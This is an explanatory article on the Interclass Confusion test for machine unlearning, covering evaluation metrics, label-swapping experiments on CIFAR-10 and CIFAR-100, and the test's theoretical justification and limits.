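# The Interclass Confusion Test for Machine Unlearning

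## Machine unlearning and how its success is measured

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training samples from a trained machine-learning model without training a new one from scratch. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, who envisioned systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly". Checking whether the removal worked is a separate problem, and it is harder than it looks. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the Interclass Confusion (IC) test to check this in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes.

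### Why anyone deletes training data

Much of the early work had a legal motive. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and the California Consumer Privacy Act grants a version of the same right. The European Data Protection Board chose erasure for its 2025 coordinated enforcement action because it is one of the most frequently invoked rights under the GDPR, according to JD Supra's *Right to Erasure in the Spotlight* (2025). Erasing a record from a database is fairly simple, but removing its influence from a model that has already trained on it is harder. In *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, a report commissioned by the same board, Shrishak (2025) distinguishes deleting the personal data from deleting their influence on the trained model, which is the kind of deletion that unlearning concerns.

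Developers also unlearn data for reasons unrelated to privacy. They may discover after training that some samples are mislabelled, outdated or poisoned, and want to remove their effects. Poisoned samples are ones an attacker added to the training set, for instance to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a small visual pattern appears. The reason for removal affects how success should be measured. Samples withdrawn for privacy are mostly ordinary and correct, so removing them should hardly change the model's visible behaviour, whereas removing corrupted samples is meant to change it.

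Researchers now also use the word "unlearning" for removing dangerous knowledge or an artist's style from large generative models. Triantafillou and colleagues think this is a separate problem that deserves a separate name, because the goal is to remove a whole concept using a few examples of it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that changing a model's outputs is not unlearning unless it removes the influence of a precisely specified set of samples. The IC test came from work on this narrower problem.

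### Retraining, and why people look for something cheaper

A simple and correct method is to discard the model, remove the unwanted samples from the training data, and train a new model on the rest. Shrishak considers this effective for small models. Large models are very expensive to train, and the expense recurs with every new batch of removal requests. The developer must also still have the training data.

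Unwanted samples are difficult to remove directly from a neural network because it does not store each sample in a separate place. Training makes many small updates to the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and each update starts from the weights that all the earlier ones produced. A sample used early in training therefore affects every later update, and researchers can estimate its effects only roughly and with a lot of computation.

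### Terms and definitions

The samples that an unlearning algorithm has to remove form the *deletion set*; many papers call it the forget set. What is left of the training data is the *retained data*. Write $D$ for the full training data, $S$ for the deletion set and $A$ for the training procedure. Three models then matter:

- the *original model* $A(D)$, trained on everything;
- the *unlearned model* $U(A(D), S, D)$, which the unlearning algorithm $U$ returns when given the original model, the deletion set and the data;
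- the *retrained model* $A(D \setminus S)$, trained from scratch on the retained data alone.

The retrained model is the reference for the other two. The starting weights and the order of the training samples are random, so two training runs on identical data produce different models. The usual requirement is therefore *indistinguishability* rather than equality with a single retrained model: over many runs, unlearned models should have the same distribution as models trained without the deletion set.

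*Exact unlearning* meets that demand in full. The definition in *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) amounts to the condition

$$\mathcal{P}(U(A(D), S, D)) = \mathcal{P}(A(D \setminus S)),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ stands for the distribution of models that a procedure produces. Retraining satisfies this trivially. A less wasteful exact method is SISA (short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), in which the developer splits the training data into shards that do not overlap, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. A deletion then affects only the shard that held the sample. With twenty equal shards, one deletion costs about a twentieth of a full retraining. A hundred deletions scattered at random will usually reach all twenty shards, however, and the saving is gone. The developer also has to adopt the scheme before training begins, so it is no help with an ordinary model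 that already exists.

*Inexact unlearning*, which much of the literature calls approximate unlearning, settles for coming close. The algorithm adjusts the weights of the original model, for example by a short spell of further training, and the result should resemble a retrained model at a fraction of the cost. One common way to make "close" precise borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory that limits how much any single record can affect a result. An algorithm achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

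$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two procedures exchanged. Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$. If retraining lands in some set of models 20% of the time, unlearning must land there between roughly 18% and 22% of the time. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning again.

Researchers can prove such a bound for some simple models, but mostly not for deep networks. Checking it by experiment would mean comparing two distributions over millions of weights, where each sample from one of them requires a full training run. Researchers who propose an inexact algorithm therefore generally rely on indirect evidence.

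### The measures in use when the IC test appeared

By early 2022 the literature offered several kinds of indirect evidence, and five of them matter here.

*Relearning time* measures how quickly an unlearned model learns the deleted samples again, since leftover information should make this faster. The evaluator trains the unlearned model on those samples and counts the steps until its loss on them (a measure of how far its answers are from the labels) returns to the original model's level, then does the same with a retrained model. If the retrained model needs twelve passes through the data and the unlearned model needs two, the deletion was probably superficial.

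To measure the *distance between weights*, the evaluator lists the weights of the unlearned model and of a retrained model as two vectors, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$, and computes the length of their difference, $\lVert \theta_u - \theta_r \rVert_2$, sometimes layer by layer. This distance needs a baseline, because two retrained models that differ only in their random initial weights are already some distance apart.

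An evaluator can also compare the models' outputs instead of their weights. A classifier usually returns a probability for each class, so the evaluator gives the unlearned and retrained models the same inputs and averages the gap between their answers. If the unlearned model returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes on one photograph, and the retrained model returns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the absolute differences add up to 0.2. Some researchers prefer to measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

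The simplest measure is *error on the deleted samples*, the share of the deletion set that the unlearned model gets wrong. It is also the easiest to misread, because the target is the retrained model's error, not the highest possible error. A retrained model gets many deleted samples right because it has trained on others like them. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a score from Feldman. For a sample $x$ with label $y$, the score is the probability that a model trained with the sample predicts $y$, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. An ordinary picture of a cat might score $1 - 0.95 = 0.05$, so deleting it should barely change the prediction. A cat picture mislabelled "chair" scores close to 1, because no model would predict "chair" without having trained on that mislabelled picture. Successfully deleting it should therefore change the prediction from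 "chair" to something else.

The last type of test is the *membership inference attack*, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether a sample was in its training data. These attacks work because models tend to be more confident on samples they trained on than on new ones. In the basic version, the evaluator mixes deleted samples with an equal number that were never in the training data and uses the attack to tell them apart. If it is right only about half the time, no better than chance, researchers count the deletion as a success. Shrishak calls this unreliable because a well-built model may resist such attacks even before any data is deleted.

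Papers also report the model's accuracy on the retained data and on test data, plus the running time, because an unlearning algorithm isn't useful if it makes the model much less accurate or takes as long as retraining.

Researchers still measure unlearning much as they did in 2022. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes accuracy on the deleted and retained data as the most widely used measure, and membership inference as another common one. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reports much the same and adds that recent studies question whether such measures capture the removal of information. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), Cianfarani and Cohen note that there is still little standardisation in how success is measured, and they consider the methods themselves not yet ready for large-scale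 deployment.

### Which samples evaluators deleted

A measure's result also depends on the deletion set. The two standard choices in older evaluations were a random sample of the training data and an entire class, such as every picture of an automobile.

Deleting random examples and deleting a whole class are very different experiments. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. If an evaluator deletes 500 images at random, each class loses about 50 and keeps about 4,950, so the retrained model will behave almost exactly like the original. If the evaluator deletes all 5,000 automobiles, the retrained model has no examples of the class and misclassifies essentially every automobile. Cianfarani and Cohen warn against expecting real deletion requests to look like a random draw, because the requests will depend on the people who make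 them and on the data.

### The confusion matrix

Accuracy counts how many answers a classifier gets wrong, but leaves out which wrong answers it gives. A confusion matrix supplies this. It is a table with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class, and each cell holds the number of samples with that combination. Here is an invented example with 100 test pictures per class:

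| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Dog | 11 | 88 | 1 |
| Truck | 1 | 2 | 97 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers, 275 out of 300, for an accuracy of about 92%. The other cells hold the 25 mistakes, and in 19 of these the model mistook a cat for a dog or a dog for a cat. Another classifier could have the same accuracy with its mistakes spread evenly over all six off-diagonal cells, so accuracy alone would not distinguish the two.

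The same table is useful for comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes this comparison on CIFAR-10, with automobiles as the deleted class. The unlearned model classified many automobile pictures as trucks and a small portion as ships, and the retrained model showed a similar pattern. This is better evidence that the models behave alike than their both failing on automobiles, since two models can fail on the same class but make different errors.

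### The Interclass Confusion test

The IC test uses one part of the confusion matrix to check deletion. The evaluator picks two classes, such as cats and dogs, and swaps the labels of some training samples from each. A model trained on this data confuses the two classes more often than it otherwise would. The evaluator then gives the swapped samples to an unlearning algorithm as the deletion set, counts how often the unlearned model still mistakes one class for the other, and compares the result with that of a retrained model. The test requires only the model's predictions, not its weights. Goel, Prabhu and four co-authors first posted the idea as a preprint on 17 January 2022, under the title *Evaluating Inexact Unlearning Requires Revisiting Forgetting*. A revision in February 2022 kept that title, and a second revision on 22 February 2023 renamed the paper *Towards Adversarial Evaluations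 for Inexact Machine Unlearning*.

The paper's argument for the test changed along with its title. According to the abstract of *Evaluating Inexact Unlearning Requires Revisiting Forgetting*, indistinguishability from a retrained model is an unnecessary goal, and its practical relaxations are insufficient. The abstract says unlearning should instead aim to forget all information specific to the deletion set while keeping the model useful and using few resources. The 2023 abstract omits this claim. It starts with criteria that an evaluation method should satisfy and reports that no existing method satisfied them all.

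The paper seems never to have appeared in a journal or at a conference. The first author's page lists only the preprint, and *Machine Unlearning*, a publication page from the Precog research group at IIIT Hyderabad, leaves the venue blank. In 2026 Triantafillou and colleagues still cited the paper as a preprint. Goel included the test in his degree thesis, which IIIT Hyderabad summarises in a May 2024 entry titled *Shashwat Goel*. *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a follow-up by five of the six authors, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. It deals with the case where the developer has found only some of the bad samples.

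## Why the test plants a known error

Deleting ordinary training samples changes a classifier very little, so an evaluator has little to measure. In one experiment in *Evaluating Inexact Unlearning Requires Revisiting Forgetting*, the deletion set was 4,000 random images from CIFAR-10. The original model misclassified 0.2% of them, and the model retrained without them misclassified 9.2%. Successful deletion should therefore raise the error on these images, but so would damaging the model. Using this error as the measure also penalises good generalisation, because a model that has forgotten the images but generalises well enough to misclassify only 5% of them looks less thoroughly unlearned than one that misclassifies 9%.

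In a second experiment, the 4,000 deleted images were cats labelled "dog" and dogs labelled "cat". The original model confused the two animals on 76% of these images, and the retrained model on 9%. With the labels swapped, a lower rate is now a good sign for both the deletion and the model's accuracy. The evaluator also knows which mistake to count because they planted it.

*Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (Izzo, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed an earlier test that plants a signal, the feature injection test for linear and logistic models. The evaluator adds an artificial input feature that equals 1 for the samples due for deletion and 0 for all others, and ensures that the marked samples all have the same label. The model learns a large weight for this feature because the feature predicts the label perfectly. In a model retrained without the marked samples, the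 feature is always 0, and the usual penalty on large weights pushes its weight to 0. The score is the weight after unlearning divided by the weight before, so 0 means complete removal and 1 means none. A deep network has no single weight that stores "cats are dogs", so the IC test has to measure its planted signal in the predictions.

### Three requirements for an evaluation

The 2023 revision sets three requirements for a test of unlearning. Any model that is indistinguishable from one trained without the deletion set should pass. Scores should be comparable between unlearning algorithms that use different training procedures. The test should also check how the deleted samples affect predictions on unseen data, because a model may no longer memorize particular mislabelled cats and still misclassify new ones.

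The strictness of the necessity requirement depends on which models count as references. Goel and colleagues accept models from any training procedure that uses only the retained data. A developer could, for example, retrain on that data with half the usual number of passes or a different learning rate. The resulting models may differ considerably from those the usual procedure produces, but they were not trained on the deletion set either, so an evaluation that fails them is detecting something other than incomplete deletion.

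A randomly initialised network is the extreme case, because it hasn't been trained and so contains no information about the deleted data. But its weights are far from those of any particular retrained model and its outputs are arbitrary, so it fails a comparison of either. It is also a useless classifier, but the 2022 version treats that as a separate defect from failing to forget.

The 2022 version has a narrower form of the necessity requirement, namely that an evaluation should not penalise a model for being more accurate. Its table of existing measures comes out as follows:

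| Measure | Does not penalise a better model | Comparable across training procedures | Checks unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning time | No | No | No |
| Distance between weights | No | No | Yes |
| Distance between outputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Error after deleting random samples or a class | No | Yes | Yes |
| Membership inference attack | Yes | Yes | No |

Relearning times aren't comparable because they are very sensitive to the training procedure. Weight distance can't compare networks with different architectures because they have no matching weights to subtract. Unlike most of the other metrics, membership inference doesn't penalise accuracy, but it cannot detect how the deleted samples affected the model's predictions on new ones.

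Some of these entries are generous, including those for the IC test, which gets a "yes" in every column of the same table. An evaluator can compute an IC score for any classifier, whatever its architecture, but the score still depends on how the developer trained the original model. When Goel and colleagues halved the number of passes through the data, the original model confused 2,187 of the 4,000 swapped samples, down from 3,054, before any unlearning. They conclude that a fair comparison of unlearning algorithms needs similarly trained original models.

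Later researchers have drawn up other lists, mostly for language models. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, require a measure to be faithful, meaning that it scores models with the targeted knowledge higher than models without it. They trained 30 varied models with the knowledge and 30 without, then checked how well each measure separated the two groups. A common measure of word overlap reached 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. This experiment tests the necessity requirement, because a measure does worse when a model that never saw the data looks as if it had.

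*Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) adds the requirement that a measure should work without a retrained model, because nobody has one outside the laboratory. The IC test meets this requirement only partly. Its score can be calculated without a retrained model but not interpreted, because the test has no fixed pass mark. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) tries to repair membership inference by replacing raw attack accuracy with a score modelled on the games that cryptographers use to analyse security protocols. This should give a better-calibrated number, but it still measures how well the deleted samples can be recognised and not how they affect other samples.

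### Theorem 1: similar weights, different behaviour

Weight distance, which seems the most direct of the older measures, can be small between two networks that behave differently, even when their test errors are also close. Theorem 1 in the 2023 revision proves this by constructing two linear networks (networks that only multiply and add) whose weights and test errors can be arbitrarily close while their fairness and robustness are far apart. Unfairness here is the gap between the error rates of a majority and a minority group, and robustness concerns how often a small change to the input can cause a wrong answer.

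A small case with three inputs and two layers is enough to see how this works. Each layer multiplies each input by a weight. The network then adds the three results and answers "plus" if the sum is positive and "minus" if it is negative. The weights are:

- first layer of network 1: 1, 1 and 0;
- first layer of network 2: 1, 1 and 0.01;
- second layer of both networks: 1, 1 and 500.

The networks differ in one weight, by 0.01. But the second layer multiplies that difference by 500, so network 1 computes $x_1 + x_2$ while network 2 computes $x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3$. Now suppose that the data consist of four inputs, two common and two rare:

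| Input | Correct answer | Share of data | Sum in network 1 | Sum in network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | Plus | 49.5% | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, −1, 0) | Minus | 49.5% | −2 | −2 |
| (1, 1, −1) | Plus | 0.5% | 2 | −3 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | Minus | 0.5% | −2 | 3 |

Network 1 makes no mistakes and network 2 has a test error of 1%, so they are almost identical by the usual measures. But network 2 gets every minority input wrong and every majority input right, a gap in accuracy of 100 percentage points, while network 1 has no gap.

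To compare robustness, suppose an attacker can move an input by a distance of at most 0.5. Changing (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, −0.5) gives network 2 a sum of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which flips its answer, and the mirror image of this change works on the other common input. Network 1 doesn't use the third coordinate, and spreading the change over the first two lowers its sum only from 2 to about 1.3. The attacker can therefore make network 2 wrong on all of the data but can't make network 1 wrong on any of it.

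The robustness inequality in the theorem's statement has the networks the wrong way round. With $\alpha$ for the minority's share of the data and $R_{\text{adv}}$ for the error under attack, the statement has

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\text{network 1}) - R_{\text{adv}}(\text{network 2}) \ge 1 - 2\alpha,$$

and the last line of the proof repeats it. The construction gives this inequality with the two networks exchanged, because network 2 is the fragile one. The slip leaves the conclusion standing.

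The first-layer difference need not be 0.01. A difference of 0.0001 has the same effect if the later weight is 50,000. A factor of 500 looks less contrived when it is spread over several layers. In a ten-layer version, a factor of 2 in each of the nine later layers multiplies the difference by 512.

Network 2's mistakes are a small case of interclass confusion. It swaps "plus" and "minus" on the rare inputs, and neither the weight distance nor the overall test error reveals much of this. That is a good reason to look for a specific mistake in a specific group. But the theorem only proves that such a pair of networks exists, using two built by hand. It doesn't show that training or unlearning algorithms produce such pairs.

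In experiments, being close to a retrained model in one respect has been weak evidence of being close to it in another. Izzo and colleagues had already trained linear models on 2,100 Yelp reviews by 200 users, then deleted groups of reviews with an existing method that estimates how much each sample had influenced the weights. The method did well on distance to the retrained weights, but for larger groups it failed to remove the injected signal. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) found a different mismatch in models that take both images and text. Of 170 unlearned models that still performed well on the retained data, 132 were closer to the retrained model's accuracy scores than the original model was, but 159 were farther from the retrained model in their internal activations.

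Even a distance of zero would not prove that a developer had unlearned the data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that different training data can lead to the same weights. A network learns from small batches of samples, and each update depends only on the batch's average gradient, the direction in which the weights should move. A developer can therefore replace a batch that contains a deleted sample with one that doesn't but gives almost the same update, which Thudi and colleagues call forging. By repeating this, the developer can reach the original model without training on the deleted samples, and could then claim to have unlearned them without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning depends on which algorithm the developer ran, and that the final weights alone cannot prove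 it.

### The necessity argument

If a model shows a property found only in the deletion set, it has not unlearned that property. In the IC test, that property is confusing cats with dogs. Apart from a few labelling errors already in the dataset, no retained sample labels a cat as a dog. If the unlearned model calls cats dogs much more often than models trained only on the retained data, the samples with swapped labels are the obvious explanation. A model must pass the test to be indistinguishable from a retrained one, because a retrained model would not show this extra confusion, but passing does not prove unlearning.

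The strict form of this argument is false. Take a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture. It has learned nothing from the swapped samples, or from any others. Give it 100 cats and 100 dogs, and it gets all the cats right and calls all 100 dogs cats. Its *targeted error*, the share of cats and dogs that it assigns to the other class of the pair, is

$$\frac{0 + 100}{200} = 50\%.$$

In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Goel and colleagues, the original model, trained on the swapped labels, confused 901 of 2,000 unseen images of cats and dogs, or 45%. A classifier that has learned nothing has a higher targeted error than this, so targeted error alone would suggest that it retains more of the deleted information than the original model does.

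The argument fails when it moves from the data to the model. Only the deletion set contains swapped labels, but a model can also confuse cats with dogs for other reasons, such as not having learned to tell them apart. The randomly initialised network has the same problem. Suppose it assigns every picture to the same one of ten classes. Its targeted error is 50% if that class is "cat" or "dog" and 0% if it is "truck", although the network is equally unable to tell the classes apart in both cases.

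### Which training procedures to allow

The counterexample matters if the reference can come from any training procedure on the retained data. One such procedure ignores the data and returns the always-"cat" classifier. That classifier is then indistinguishable from an acceptable reference but still fails the IC test, so passing the test is not necessary for unlearning.

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, met a related difficulty when they defined forgetting. Their definition requires the unlearned model to match some reference that does not depend on the deletion set, and they point out that a constant satisfies this trivially. Their remedy was to ask for usefulness at the same time, by minimising

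$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{ret}}(w)\right] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(P_{\text{unl}} \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The first term is the average loss of the unlearned weights $w$ on the retained data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of unlearned weights and that of the reference, weighted by $\lambda$. A constant classifier makes the second term zero but increases the first.

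A simpler remedy is to require a minimum accuracy on the retained data. Khan and colleagues set theirs at 70% and analysed the models below it separately, which was sensible because in those collapsed models the unlearning methods ranked in the opposite order by error on deleted data. But an overall minimum is still too weak for the IC test. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 4,000 training images per class, and swapping the labels of 2,000 cats and 2,000 dogs left 36,000 retained images, of which 2,000 were dogs. A classifier that called every dog a cat but labelled everything else correctly would score 94% on the retained images, with a targeted error of 50%. The minimum therefore has to apply to the two confused classes.

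Forging is one reason for a second condition. A developer who knows which samples were swapped might choose batches of retained data that imitate the original model's updates, and so reproduce its confusion without using any swapped samples. Thudi and colleagues did this with ordinary data. Imitating thousands of swapped cats and dogs with correctly labelled ones may well be much harder, if it is possible at all. But the definition by Golatkar and colleagues rules out forging because their reference must not depend on the deletion set. They note that otherwise the reference could train on all the data, and the untouched original model would count as a success.

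The argument thus needs training procedures that are chosen without reference to the deletion set and that learn from the retained data to tell the two classes apart. Write $\mathcal{T}$ for the procedures that meet both conditions, $D \setminus S$ for the retained data and $e$ for the targeted error. Suppose there is a threshold $\tau$ such that

$$e\left(T'(D \setminus S)\right) \le \tau \quad \text{for every } T' \in \mathcal{T},$$

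in all but a negligible share of training runs. An unlearning algorithm whose models regularly exceed $\tau$ then cannot be indistinguishable from any acceptable reference, and the necessity argument holds. Without the restriction, $\tau$ would have to be at least 50%, and the original model in the CIFAR-10 experiment would pass untouched.

One could avoid this difficulty by allowing only the developer's own training procedure. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls such definitions anchored and considers them generally impossible to audit. They exclude the always-"cat" classifier, but they also exclude a model trained competently on the retained data with a different learning rate, which was the original objection to comparing everything with one retrained model. Khan and colleagues likewise call their retrained model a useful reference rather than a gold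 standard, because other valid models of the retained data may exist.

For cats and dogs, the choice among reasonable training procedures seems to matter little. Goel and colleagues trained models in four ways: normally, with half the passes over the data, with CutMix (which pastes part of one training image into another), and with both changes. The retrained models confused between 9% and 11% of the unseen cats and dogs, and the original models between 43% and 48%. Four procedures are a small sample of $\mathcal{T}$, but the gap is large enough that the test can catch an algorithm that has removed very little, even if $\tau$ is not exact.

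The restriction does make a failed test harder to interpret. Because the references must be able to tell cats from dogs, any model that has lost this ability will fail, whether the cause is leftover information from the swapped labels or damage from the unlearning algorithm. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not fully separate forgetting from accuracy. Swapped labels cause mistakes in both directions, while the always-"cat" classifier mislabels every dog and no cats, so an evaluator can tell this particular failure from the planted one by checking the two cells of the confusion matrix separately.

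## Building the confused pair, and what a run costs

To run the IC test, an evaluator needs a labelled dataset, a procedure for training classifiers on it, and an unlearning algorithm to rate. The evaluator picks two classes, A and B, as the *confused pair*, and an even number $n$, the total number of labels to change. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Draw $n/2$ training samples from class A and $n/2$ from class B.
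2. Label the A samples "B" and the B samples "A". These $n$ *swapped samples* are the deletion set. The images themselves stay as they were, and so do all the test labels.
3. Train the original model from scratch on the full training data, swapped samples included.
4. Give the unlearning algorithm the original model, the training data and a list of exactly the $n$ swapped samples. It returns the unlearned model.
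5. Train the retrained model from scratch on the retained data, using the procedure from step 3.
6. Count how often each model mistakes A for B or B for A, once on the swapped samples and once on unseen samples of the two classes.

Swapping the same number of labels in each direction keeps each class's label count unchanged, so the original model cannot learn to prefer one label just because it is more common.

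The algorithm in step 4 has to remove the swapped samples, not repair them. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which the developer corrects the bad samples and puts them back into the training data, so the target is a model that has seen every image with its right label. In the plain IC test, the retrained model never sees the swapped images, so some of its remaining confusion comes from having fewer examples of the two classes.

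### Half the cats and half the dogs

In the IC preprint's main CIFAR-10 experiment, with 40,000 training images and $n = 4{,}000$, step 2 changed the labels of half the cats and half the dogs:

| Picture shows | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Dog | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Of the 4,000 pictures now labelled "cat", 2,000 show cats and 2,000 show dogs. The label still rules out trucks and frogs, but for telling a cat from a dog it is no better than a coin toss. Information theory gives the same answer for any size of swap. If the evaluator swaps a share $f$ of each class, the label carries

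$$I(f) = 1 + f \log_2 f + (1-f)\log_2(1-f)$$

bits of information about which of the two animals is in the picture. With no swaps this is 1 bit, enough to settle the question every time. At $f = 0.1$ it is about 0.53 bits, at $f = 0.25$ about 0.19, and at $f = 0.5$ exactly zero.

In practice, the 2,000 cats that kept their labels may happen to include slightly more tabbies than the 2,000 whose labels were changed. A large network can exploit chance differences like this, or memorise the label of each picture. Neither helps it much with new pictures, so the original model's 45% confusion on unseen cats and dogs is close to the 50% expected of a model that splits them evenly between the two labels.

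Deleting the swapped samples empties the two wrong cells of the table, and a network can learn the difference between cats and dogs from the remaining pictures. This is a good reason to swap only half the labels. If the evaluator swapped every label in the pair, the labels would again fully distinguish cats from dogs, only with the names exchanged, and deleting the swapped samples would remove both classes entirely.

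The preprint's text describes this main setting as 5% of the training data, but 4,000 out of 40,000 images is 10%. The 5% figure may come from counting the 2,000 swapped images of only one class. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) also swaps half of each class and gives the share as 10%.

For CIFAR-100, the preprint uses maple and oak trees with $n = 400$. This setup has only 400 training images per class, so the swap again covers half of each class, but just 1% of the training data. The percentage of the whole dataset is a poor guide to how strong a swap is, since the 10% swap in CIFAR-10 and the 1% swap in CIFAR-100 make the labels equally useless for telling the two classes apart.

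### Choosing the pair

Wrong labels do more damage when they all fall within two classes than when they are spread randomly over the dataset. Goel and colleagues cite Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), who found that attacks that flip labels at random reduce the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier most when the flips are restricted to two classes. The Bayes-optimal classifier is the best possible classifier for a given distribution of inputs and labels.

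The test is harder when the two chosen classes look similar. The IC preprint compares five CIFAR-10 pairs, ranging from frog and horse, which look quite different, to cat and dog.

One reason is that ordinary training already leaves similar classes entangled. In *Deep Unlearning* (2023), researchers removed the whole cat class from a network trained on CIFAR-10. The original network had confused cats with dogs more often than with any other class. After the deletion, the network labelled most cats as dogs, and a retrained network also labelled many of them that way. But the unlearned network also recognised fewer dogs than before, and no other class showed such a drop. The researchers suspect that the deletion also removed features the network needed to recognise dogs. Similarly, in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, accuracy on maples fell from 73% to 47% after an algorithm unlearned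 the willows of CIFAR-100.

A second reason is probably that the fine differences between cats and dogs are of little use in training except for telling the two apart. Frogs and horses differ in colour, outline and background, and a network needs most of those features to separate both animals from the other eight classes. Swapping frog and horse labels therefore leaves the features in place and confuses only which label goes with them. But if half the labels within the cat–dog pair are wrong, learning what distinguishes the two hardly improves the network's performance in training. The unlearning algorithm then has to teach a distinction the network never properly learned, which is more work than removing a wrong association.

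Similar classes also raise the score of the reference. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives accuracies by class for a CIFAR-10 experiment that did not use the IC test:

| Class | Original model | Unlearned model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 96.2% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Dog | 84.1% | 80.1% | 77.9% |
| Cat | 78.3% | 68.9% | 67.4% |

Cats and dogs were already harder to tell apart than frogs and horses, and retraining on less data hurt performance on them more. An unlearned model that confuses a tenth of its cats and dogs might therefore be doing as well as can be expected, while the same rate for frogs and horses would look suspicious. Evaluators should compare an unlearned model's results on each pair only with those of the model retrained for that pair.

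The most similar pair of classes is not always the best choice. The test relies on the gap between the confusion rates of the retrained model and the original model, which were roughly 10% and 45% for cats and dogs. The original model's rate can't rise much above 50% when half the labels are wrong, so any confusion in the retrained model narrows the gap. The gap might be narrower in datasets with many closely related classes. In *Deep Unlearning*, for instance, a larger network confused Shih Tzus with Tibetan terriers about 10% of the time and Lhasa Apsos with them about 8%. Those rates still allow a wide gap, but it helps to check an ordinary model's confusion matrix before choosing a pair.

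### Choosing the number of swaps

A model trained on swapped labels may reproduce the wrong labels on the samples that carried them (*memorisation*), or it may confuse unseen samples of the two classes (*property generalisation*). Property generalisation needs a much larger swap than memorisation.

In their 2024 experiments, Goel and colleagues tried three sizes on each dataset, this time with all 50,000 training images:

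| Share of each class swapped | CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 images | Information left in the label | Effect on swapped samples | Effect on unseen samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 500 | 0 bits | Clear | Clear |
| 25% | 2,500 | 250 | 0.19 bits | Clear | Weaker |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 0.53 bits | Clear | None clearly visible |

Memorisation was already visible at the smallest sizes tested, 1,000 swapped images in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. Property generalisation became visible at 2,500 and 250. The paper's text gives the smallest CIFAR-10 swap as 2% of the training data, but its list of settings gives 1%, which would be 500 images. The 2% figure fits better with a caption that describes the smallest setting as "10% of single class", since 1,000 swapped images means 500 from each class of 5,000.

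When the evaluator swaps 10% of the labels, 90% of the pictures labelled "cat" still show cats, so the best guess for a new cat is still "cat". A network can learn that rule and memorise the exceptions. At half, the labels no longer favour the right answer, but "cat" remains the best guess for any smaller swap, so the weaker confusion at 25% comes from imperfect learning.

Backdoors need far fewer bad samples. In the same study, the researchers planted one by turning 0.3% of an image's pixels white in the bottom right corner and changing its label to a fixed class. This worked with only 100 altered images, or 0.2% of the training data. The white patch is the same in every altered image, and no clean image pairs it with a different label, whereas the swapped cat labels conflict with those of every correctly labelled cat.

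Labelling half the cats in a dataset "dog" is an extreme case, although Goel and colleagues point out that annotators may systematically mix up two classes if the guidelines are unclear. A smaller swap would be more like ordinary labelling errors, but the test would then lose its effect on unseen samples, which was one of the main reasons for using it. Evaluators who use small swaps should at least report results for the swapped training samples and the unseen samples separately, because a model that still gets many of the swapped samples wrong could show little confusion on the test set.

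### Counting the training runs

Every configuration of the test needs two full trainings, one for the original model and one for the retrained model. The evaluator can't reuse either for another pair or another size, because both choices change the data that the models learn from. For $p$ pairs, $s$ sizes, $a$ network architectures and $r$ random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting weights and other chance elements of a run), the evaluator has to carry out

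$$2 \cdot p \cdot s \cdot a \cdot r$$

trainings, plus $p \cdot s \cdot a \cdot r$ unlearning runs for each algorithm. Five pairs, three sizes, two architectures and three seeds come to 180 trainings and 90 unlearning runs per algorithm. Several algorithms can share the same trained models, so it's economical to test many of them together.

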